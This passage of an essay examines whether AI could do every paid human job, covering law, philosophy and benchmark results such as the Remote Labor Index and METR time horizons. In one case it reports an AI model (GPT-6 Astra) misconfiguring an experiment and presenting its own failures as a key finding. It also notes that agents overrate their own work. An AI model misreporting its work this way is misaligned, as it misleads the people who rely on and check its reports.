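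The sentencing machine might not keep matching the best judge. Véliz argues that a program can only follow proxies for moral reasons, and that proxies fail in new situations. For example, a program that avoids making people cry will go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. The sentencing machine might likewise fail at the first crime unlike any of the 10,000 cases. If so, it lacks a skill that the best judge has, and it hasn't passed the test. So let us assume that it handles new cases as well as she does.

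Suppose a judge has secretly spent the past year reading out a machine's rulings as her own, and every ruling was the one she would have made herself. Many people would still feel that the defendants had been wronged, which suggests that they care about more than the rulings themselves. But the judge also deceived everyone, and the deception alone might explain their reaction.

To remove the deception, suppose parliament openly gives the machine the power to pass sentence. The machine sentences a man to six years in prison, as the judge would have done. Has he lost anything?

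On Véliz's view he has, because the machine that sentenced him couldn't understand what it is like to lose six years. Others would say that one human judging another involves a kind of solidarity that a machine can't share. These are serious reasons to insist on a human judge. But the best judge can't hear every case, so the man's real alternative is probably an average one. If average judges get more sentences wrong than the machine does, insisting on a human means that some people will spend longer in prison than they should.

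Suppose, finally, that the machine misreads the man's record and gives him two years too many. An appeal court can shorten the sentence, the state can compensate him, and engineers can correct the fault for everyone. A human judge could also be blamed, but that often has little practical effect, since many legal systems protect judges from being sued for honest mistakes. They hold judges to account mainly through published reasons, appeals and, in extreme cases, removal from office. A machine could be held to account in the same ways, if its published reasons were the real ones. American judges have already used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the scores were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The remaining difference is that a human judge can regret the mistake and apologize sincerely.

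Whether the machine does the judge's job therefore depends on what the job includes. The machine does the sentencing work that the state pays for, but it doesn't hold the office of judge unless the law gives it that office. If a judge has to decide from conscience, the machine can't do the whole job unless it is a moral agent, however good its sentences are.

The capability claim compares machines with people on quality and cost, so it seems right to test it against the work of sentencing alone. On that reading, the machine can do the job. But anyone who defends the claim this way has to accept that it could be true even if states had excellent reasons never to let a machine sentence anybody.

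### Moral limits and the law

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would be left if machines were more productive than people at every economically useful task. Besides an economic limit on what machines would end up doing, he describes "moral limits", where people believe a human ought to do the task, and "preference limits", where they would prefer a human to do it.

Moral limits restrict what AI is allowed to do, and as Susskind points out, how stable they are depends on the reasons behind them. Some people want a human judge because they expect her decisions to be fairer or easier to explain, and a good enough machine would remove that reason. Others think that only a human may judge a human, whatever the results, so better machines would not answer their objection. Even so, they might give up this view as the disadvantages of acting on it grew.

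Practical pressure can also erode a moral limit while people still believe in it. When Sparrow asked the manager of the US Army's robotics programme about human control, the manager quickly insisted that a human operator would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow expected this requirement to last only for the short to medium term. The military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons for letting them choose targets, and as battles get faster, waiting for a human becomes a disadvantage.

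Some legislatures have turned moral limits into law, but these laws reserve fewer decisions for people than they may appear to. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A typical case is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. But the right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

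Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive, which also lets national law authorise fully automated decisions if the person can at least obtain human intervention. European data protection law alone would therefore not prevent a country from adopting the sentencing machine, although the country would have to provide human intervention if the man asked for it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems, which include some that help judges to research and apply the law, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, as people did on the warships near the *Vincennes*. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make or approve each decision, but the Act's preamble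 says that in courts the final decision must remain a human one.

American states have passed narrower rules for particular jobs. In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a ban protects the manager's role, but it need not stop software from recommending whom to fire.

In 2025 Illinois went further by restricting therapy to licensed professionals, who may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use it for administrative work and for treatment plans that they review and approve. The law exempts religious counselling, so a chatbot in Illinois may be allowed to do that part of a priest's job.

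None of these laws depends on machines being unable to do the work. Illinois would have had little need to forbid AI therapy if nobody had offered it or seemed likely to. Legislatures can also relax these laws. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows most fully automated decisions, with safeguards. A law that reserves a decision for a person still leaves the preparatory work open to machines. A court where one judge approves a sentencing machine's rulings might comply with a strict law and still need far fewer judges.

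### Preference limits and the demand for people

People's preference for human work limits demand for machines. Susskind's best example is chess. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov hoped that teams of humans and computers would remain stronger than computers alone. They didn't, and it is no longer clear that the human adds anything. Yet by 2022 human chess was more popular than it had been for decades. People want to see what a human mind can do, even when a machine plays better.

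Susskind is more cautious about empathy. Many shoppers who used to get a friendly word from a cashier wanted the groceries more, and now use automated checkouts. Machines have made a lot of progress in understanding someone's emotional state, but he thinks they have made none in feeling it. A dying patient may want someone to share her suffering as well as manage it. A machine that feels nothing can't share it, although it might satisfy her if it convinced her that it felt something.

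Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks demand for services where the human element matters will grow. The journalist Ezra Klein sets out the argument in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). As technology makes one thing plentiful, something else becomes scarce. Food was once scarce, then manufactured goods, then expert knowledge. If AI makes expert knowledge plentiful, human attention will be scarce, and people who get richer tend to spend more on services such as tutors who know their children or doctors who make house calls. Imas calls this the "relational sector". Klein's example is that there are more baristas than ever, even though home espresso machines are everywhere.

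The general pattern is plausible, but coffee is weak evidence for it. People also go to a café for somewhere to sit and a reason to leave the house, and they might accept a robot behind the counter if the place were otherwise the same. To find out how much they value the barista, we would need to see how they chose between a café with a barista and a cheaper one with a robot.

*AI Promises Humanity One Last Job*, a Scientific American opinion piece by the business-school academics Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, rejects the idea that the human touch will protect the jobs of doctors and psychologists. They suggest that AI could handle the diagnosis and advice while friends and family provided the human touch for free. This is a good objection to counting every wish for company as a future job. They also argue that the last paid job will be giving AI feedback about what people want, and that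 even this job will disappear once a computer understands people completely. But a computer could understand a wish completely and still be unable to fulfil it, as when chess fans want to watch a human play.

Preferences may be the least stable of these limits. Susskind doubts that many people would choose a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, and he thinks that some may come to prefer art because a machine made it. Klein reports that the time young people spend with friends fell from about 12 hours a week in 2003 to about five in 2024. He worries that they are losing the skills that the relational sector would pay for, but they might also be losing some of their desire for the human contact it would sell. Price also matters, since a patient who would pay an extra 20 dollars to see a human doctor may not pay 200, especially if the machine is less likely to miss a tumour.

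## Whether any human work is beyond machines in principle

Some philosophers and scientists say there is work no machine could ever do, even if the law allowed it and nobody objected. If they are right about even one occupation, the capability claim is false for 2056 and for any later date.

### The argument from physics

The case against them starts from the workers themselves:

1. Every worker is a physical system.
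2. Whatever a physical system does at work, a computer or some other artificial device could do closely enough for the job.
3. So, for every job, some possible machine could do the work.
4. People could build that machine and run it for no more than the worker costs.

Step 1 follows from physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical. Someone who thinks the mind is more than the brain can also accept this step, as long as they think physical causes fully explain what workers say and do.

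Step 2 needs more than physicalism. It usually rests on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Deutsch also meant a quantum computer, because he had shown that an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. In his 2008 lecture slides, Nilsson quoted a more direct assumption from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that a computer has everything it needs for intelligent action. He added that this was "just a hypothesis".

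Step 2 doesn't have to depend on computation, though. If brains use some physical process that computers can't simulate, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. An exact physical copy of a nurse could do her job, but the copy would be a person with the same claim to wages, so it wouldn't support the capability claim. For the argument to work, a machine must match the results of the nurse's work, but it can differ from her in every other way. This is a much weaker requirement than copying her, but physicalism alone doesn't guarantee that such a machine is possible.

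Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Human workers prove that matter can be arranged to do the job using only the energy in a person's daily food, but not that anyone can find a different arrangement that also works, or make it for less than a worker's wage.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a closed room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes back replies so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of it. A computer also manipulates symbols by following instructions, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

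Some critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, which as a whole might understand Chinese. But even if Searle is right, a company that hired the room to answer its Chinese customers would still get replies as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle built this into the story, since nobody would be tempted to credit the room with understanding if its replies were bad. He concludes that understanding is missing even when the replies are perfect, which gives no reason to expect worse replies. Machines could therefore understand nothing and still do every paid job. Even *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) grants that well-engineered systems show "as-if" understanding, because people designed them to.

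Understanding seems to matter more in jobs where it is part of the service. In *Basically intelligent*, Vigil considers a caretaker, who cleans and keeps records but also breaks bad news and earns people's trust. Empathy comforts us partly because we believe the other person knows what we are going through, and a machine with an invented life story might seem like a fraud to us. Vigil answers that we also learn from Hamlet, who never existed, and suggests that a machine that acts as if it understands may be good enough for every task.

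The comparison with Hamlet is weak because a theatre audience knows he is invented, while a patient might not know that the machine's past is. But a carer doesn't need an invented past. A young nurse who has never been seriously ill can comfort dying patients without pretending otherwise. Patients who insist on real fellow feeling want a person, but the claim about what machines can do doesn't cover that preference.

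### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that minds are not machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F strong enough for simple arithmetic, one can construct a sentence, G(F), which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Because F is consistent, it can't prove G(F), so G(F) is true. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's claim that every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Lucas concluded that, for any machine offered as a model of his mind, he could see the truth of a sentence that the machine couldn't prove, so he couldn't be that machine.

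But Lucas can see only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, he has to know that F is consistent, which he could not check if F were a complete description of his own brain. Penrose's broad version of the argument assumes that the procedures available to mathematicians "ought all to be knowable", as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* quotes him. The argument depends on this assumption, which may be false because a brain might follow procedures far too complicated for its owner to read. Penrose answers this objection with a more intricate argument, which critics have also disputed.

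Alan Turing had a simpler reply, quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009). He observed that the argument depends on the machine never making errors, which intelligence doesn't require. Human mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a machine could do the same.

Even if Lucas were right, hardly anyone is paid to recognise the Gödel sentence of a particular machine. Universities want new theorems from their mathematicians, and a machine that couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence might still prove plenty of those. Penrose's view is a stronger objection, because he thinks that mathematical insight in general depends on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, computers may fall short in research mathematics and perhaps in other work. But engineers might still build another kind of machine that used the same physics as the brain.

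### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you can't explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do the same.

This was a serious obstacle while programmers wrote the rules by hand, because they could only write down what somebody could tell them. A nurse can explain how to take a patient's blood pressure, but if you ask her how she knew that a patient was about to get worse, she may only be able to say that he looked wrong. Computers therefore took over routine calculation, while much of the work that depends on judgement and common sense stayed with people. The economist David Autor called this effect on jobs "Polanyi's paradox".

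The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader objection in the 1970s. As Vigil explains it, Dreyfus thought that people are always already in a situation, and that their sense of it determines what matters and even what counts as a fact. They don't start from neutral facts and then interpret them. For example, a visitor's handbag on the floor of a ward doesn't matter to a nurse until a patient with a walking frame gets up. A programmer could add a rule about handbags, but would then need another rule for when it applies, and so on. Unlike Searle's objection, Dreyfus's implies that machines would fail at the work, so their successes count against it.

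Machine learning avoids the need to state the rule. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its own answers are close to the right ones. Nobody could write down what makes a photograph a picture of a dog, but in 2012 a neural network learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, much better than earlier programs had. Its developers couldn't fully explain how it recognised a dog, so its knowledge was in a sense tacit too. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can usually interpret a remark in context, although nobody gave them rules for doing so.

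This method needs examples, and tacit skills often leave no record. The nurse's glance at her patient, for instance, doesn't appear in the chart. Landgrebe and Smith think machines can never acquire practical intelligence, which works below consciousness, because nobody could ever supply the training data. But cameras could record much of what the nurse saw, and the patient's condition the next day would show whether she was right. Machines can also produce their own examples by trying things and seeing what happens, as apprentices do. The claim that nobody could ever supply the data therefore seems too strong, although gathering it for manual skills may be slow and expensive.

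A follower of Dreyfus could still say that the machine has nothing at stake, so it can't really care whether the patient falls. That may be true, but the hospital sets the purpose of the job, and it needs a machine that notices the handbag in time to prevent a fall.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith make a more general argument. They are materialists, but they deny that anyone can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a human being or of the world in which people act. Because computers can only run models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

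The technical part of their argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They illustrate how the two can differ with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier across many players is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent a round. But over many rounds, a single player's typical multiplier is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.95, a loss of 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with 100 dollars, the expected amount after 100 rounds is about 13,000 dollars, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

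Machine learning relies on averages as well. Training selects a program with a low average error on past examples, and the theory guarantees good results only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing the distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on future cases. They add that simulating a brain would require its equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings. Nobody could measure all that, and even a perfect simulation would produce only one of many possible histories.

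They accept that all this could be true and simulation could still be possible in principle, so they mainly dispute step 4, the claim that people could actually build the machine.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made the argument. He thinks they show at most that perfect models are out of reach for current mathematics, and he notes that experts they cite on complex systems call such systems "algorithmic". He also doubts that AI needs perfect models. In his terms, a machine that emulates a person has to go through the same internal steps, but one that simulates a person only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't, and Rapaport suggests judging the cars by whether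 they have fewer serious accidents.

His reply is especially strong when the question is about jobs. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. But airlines pay for weather forecasts, because a partial emulation can be exactly what the customer wants if it is accurate enough.

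Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. People who do this have no mathematical model of the process, so the work can't require one. Evolution also produced the brain without a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years, which engineers don't have. That is a reasonable point about how long the search for a working design might take, but it doesn't show that the search must fail.

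The risk they describe is real. A nursing machine trained on past patients might do badly in the first weeks of a new epidemic. Human nurses would also make more mistakes than usual, and only tests could show whether they or the machine coped better.

### The proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. What they deny is that anyone could find it in a feasible amount of time by learning from data. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

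Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the ones that would be human-like in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

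Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here *n* is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program beats chance. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number *d*. Ingenia needs only a small but non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The task is to decide, from sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, whether some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise one almost certainly doesn't.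 That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so Ingenia can't have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the resources needed become astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind. If this conclusion applied to jobs, it would count strongly against the claim that AI could do any paid human job within thirty years.

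Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Ingenia wants to learn human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on every distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is one distribution with a lot of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method might exploit that structure and learn human behaviour quickly, yet fail on Hirahara's samples.

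Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that no one can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof shows only that some problems that look learnable are intractable, which computer scientists already knew. Whether learning human behaviour is one of them remains open.

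Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption methods whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps could go into the training data and make the learning problem easier. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds that even sceptical arguments that can be stated formally are far from proof, often because a worst-case result doesn't settle the average case.

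A repaired proof would still be about imitating people, while most employers want results, such as balanced accounts or a patient's recovery. A machine can sometimes learn directly from results. Chess programs that learned by playing against themselves became stronger than any human player without copying human moves. Predicting people matters more in jobs such as negotiating or writing comedy, but the humans who do those jobs also predict people imperfectly.

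### Why the argument gives no date

None of these objections identifies a paid job that no machine could do. Human workers are physical systems, and together they do every job there is. It is therefore very likely that no paid work is beyond machines in principle, but it isn't certain, because step 2 rests on an unproved assumption. Anyone who thinks a particular job is impossible for machines should be able to say what the human worker has that affects the work and that no artificial device could have.

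But the argument from physics was just as strong in 1950 as it is in 2026, because workers were physical systems then too. They still will be in 2100, even if no machine can do a nurse's job by then. Since the argument is equally good in every year, we can't use it to work out when machines will be able to do the work. Similarly, we know from the sun that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists had worked out the main reactions by the end of the 1930s, but nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. Someone can therefore accept that machines could do all human work in principle and still give the capability claim a probability of only a few percent.

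## How much paid computer work AI can do now

To estimate when AI could do any paid job, we need to know how much paid work it can already do. This is easiest to measure for computer work, because it doesn't require a body and researchers can compare the files an AI produces with a professional's.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI, is probably the most realistic large test of this kind. It has 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers on the platform Upwork had already done for clients. The researchers bought old projects from freelancers for 41 dollars each on average, including the brief, the input files and the finished work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs,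 and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments. The freelancer's work on the median project took 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars, but a few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and 633 dollars.

An AI agent, a model that can carry out many steps on a computer by itself, gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The agent passes if most of them think its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and the client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the agent passes.

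When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects out of 240. Many failures were crude. Agents handed in corrupted files, an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next. The evaluators found that 45.6 percent of the agents' work was of poor quality and 35.7 percent was incomplete. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and data collection.

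By July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had scored about 16 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1 percent, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 percent, which would match 38 passes out of 240. The next best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 8.3 and 6.3 percent.

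The latest jump is larger. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reproduces the top of the leaderboard from 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 has 21.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra 20.8, Claude Fable 5.1 17.9 and Google's Gemini Argon 4 17.1. With so few projects, chance alone could move Fable 5.2's score by about six points in either direction. Its lead is too large to be chance, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project. The best systems from companies other than Anthropic still fail about four projects in five.

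### How far to trust the scores

Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. They could spend at most 30 dollars on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of 50 dollars, or 150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. More time and software alone don't seem to have been enough to produce the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored under 4 percent.

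The July evaluation also used a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the brief. The first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improves the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. It seems fair to allow a critic, since freelancers also check their work before sending it. But the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects both better models and a better set-up, and the published scores don't separate the two.

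The human evaluators may also make mistakes. At launch they agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise good work. Two people who each passed a random 2.5 percent of the projects without opening them would agree about 95 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, so they could easily miss a flaw that a client would find later.

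The test may also be too strict. The freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and they presumably chose good ones. No second freelancer attempted the same brief, so we don't know how often a competent person would fail to match the first one's work. It might be fairly often, especially in design. If so, a machine could be as good as the average freelancer while scoring well below 100 percent.

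Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an AI judge. Its researchers set the judge's strictness so that it passed older models about as often as people had, 3.3 percent of the time. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed the new ones two to three times as often as people had.

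One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its separate 3D model of the room was a malformed shape without textures. Anyone who opened the 3D model would notice, but opening it takes skill with professional software, which AI agents lack. The critic in the July set-up presumably lacks it too. High scores from an AI judge alone therefore deserve some suspicion, particularly when the AI model being scored is newer than those the judge's designers used to adjust it.

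### What an accepted project costs

The capability claim requires machines to do the work as cheaply as people, including the cost of failed attempts. Fable 5's limit of 150 dollars per project is below the median freelancer's price of 200. But if Fable 5 had spent its full budget on all 240 projects, the total would have been 36,000 dollars for 38 acceptable results, or about 950 dollars each, compared with the freelancers' average price of 633. Fable 5 actually spent less, because the researchers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish below it. With 99 successes, as Fable 5.2 had, the same 36,000 dollars would come to about 360 dollars each, although someone would still have to identify the acceptable results.

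The RLI's own measure of savings leaves out the cost of failure. Mazeika and colleagues call it "autoflation" and calculate it as

1 − Σ min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / Σ cost(H),

where cost(H) is the freelancer's price and cost(AI) is the price of the cheapest successful AI attempt. If every attempt fails, they treat the AI's cost as infinite, so the formula falls back on the freelancer's price. In practice, a client who tried the AI first would pay for both.

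These costs can change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, a week after the leaderboard above. The company says the model outscored Fable 5.2 on a test called Agents' Last Exam at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### GDPval and longer office work

OpenAI designed a test called GDPval to cover a wider range of occupations. It includes 44 occupations in which people do a lot of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote that complies with World Health Organization standards. Other experts compare the AI's answer with a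 professional's and either choose the one they prefer or call it a tie.

In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score on GDPval, 74 percent, winning 60 percent of the comparisons and tying 14 percent. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than the previous Astra, but gives no absolute score.

Newer models don't always do better. In its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the judge would prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so the newer model may simply have done less work on each one.

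APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that each take an expert about two hours. The agent has to find the relevant files itself, whereas GDPval provides only the files it needs. To decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, for example, the agent has to search a file system that also contains another client's files and other countries' privacy laws. An AI judge marks the answer against a list of facts. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Mercor used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so this doesn't mean that the agent could do 30 percent of a junior banker's ordinary work.

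Agents' Last Exam also tests long professional assignments, and its partial-credit scores can be much higher than its pass rates. According to the Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, a secondary report of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 earned a mean score of 42.8 percent but passed only 24 percent of the tasks. At the hardest level, most systems passed none. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra is 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, but that lead is in partial credit, so it doesn't show how many more assignments Astra can finish.

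### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Source of the tasks | Average human time | Judged by | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | real freelance projects | 29 hours | people, against a freelancer's work | 4% |
| GDPval | experts, for 44 occupations | 7 hours | people, against a professional's work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | experts, for three professions | 2 hours | an AI, against a list of facts | 30% |

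Differences between models don't explain most of the gap between 4 and 74 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the RLI, though it ran at a lower reasoning setting on the RLI.

Much of the difference between GDPval and RLI results is probably due to the kind of output. GDPval tasks usually end in a document, spreadsheet or email. RLI projects had to be ones that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which favoured images, video, sound and 3D models. Brand and Burnham point out that AI models are generally weaker at these than at text.

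A whole commission also has more parts that can go wrong. Suppose a freelance project has ten parts, the client needs all ten, and each has a 74 percent chance of being acceptable, the same as an answer on GDPval. If the errors are independent, the project's chance of success is 0.74 to the power of 10, or about 5 percent. Real errors aren't independent, and this figure is so close to the RLI score partly by luck. But the calculation shows that a model can be good at well-specified tasks and still nearly useless for complete commissions.

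The judging rules for GDPval and the RLI also differ, but only partly. The RLI requires work that the client would accept, whereas an expert on GDPval might prefer the AI's report because it is clearer, even if it contains a wrong figure that would make a client send it back. But RLI evaluators also compare the AI's work with a person's, and Brand and Burnham treat wins plus ties on GDPval as the nearest equivalent of the RLI's automation rate. The type of work therefore probably explains more of the gap than the judging rule does.

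Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on all three tests would not show that AI could replace whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. They expect AI that scores this well to change jobs, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Programmers have already seen a similar change since they started using coding agents.

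### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on work its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues' work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

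Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because they would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35 percent may also be the harder part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who did that would have wasted the experiment and misled her colleagues, even if the rest of her report was excellent.

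Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing such tasks is sensible, but it means that the average can stay low while AI does more and more of the work. In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2, which passes 41 percent of the RLI.

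### Time horizons

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task takes a person. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time skilled people doing them. They run a model on each task several times and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and we can write it as

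P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The number b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon on the same curve is h × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter than h. A 50 percent horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may need only a few minutes for each.

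METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The horizons are much shorter at an 80 percent success rate. When METR first measured Opus 4.5 in late 2025, using an earlier set of tasks, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. An employer who can't easily tell good work from bad would care more about the 80 percent figure, and many jobs would require a success rate far higher than that.

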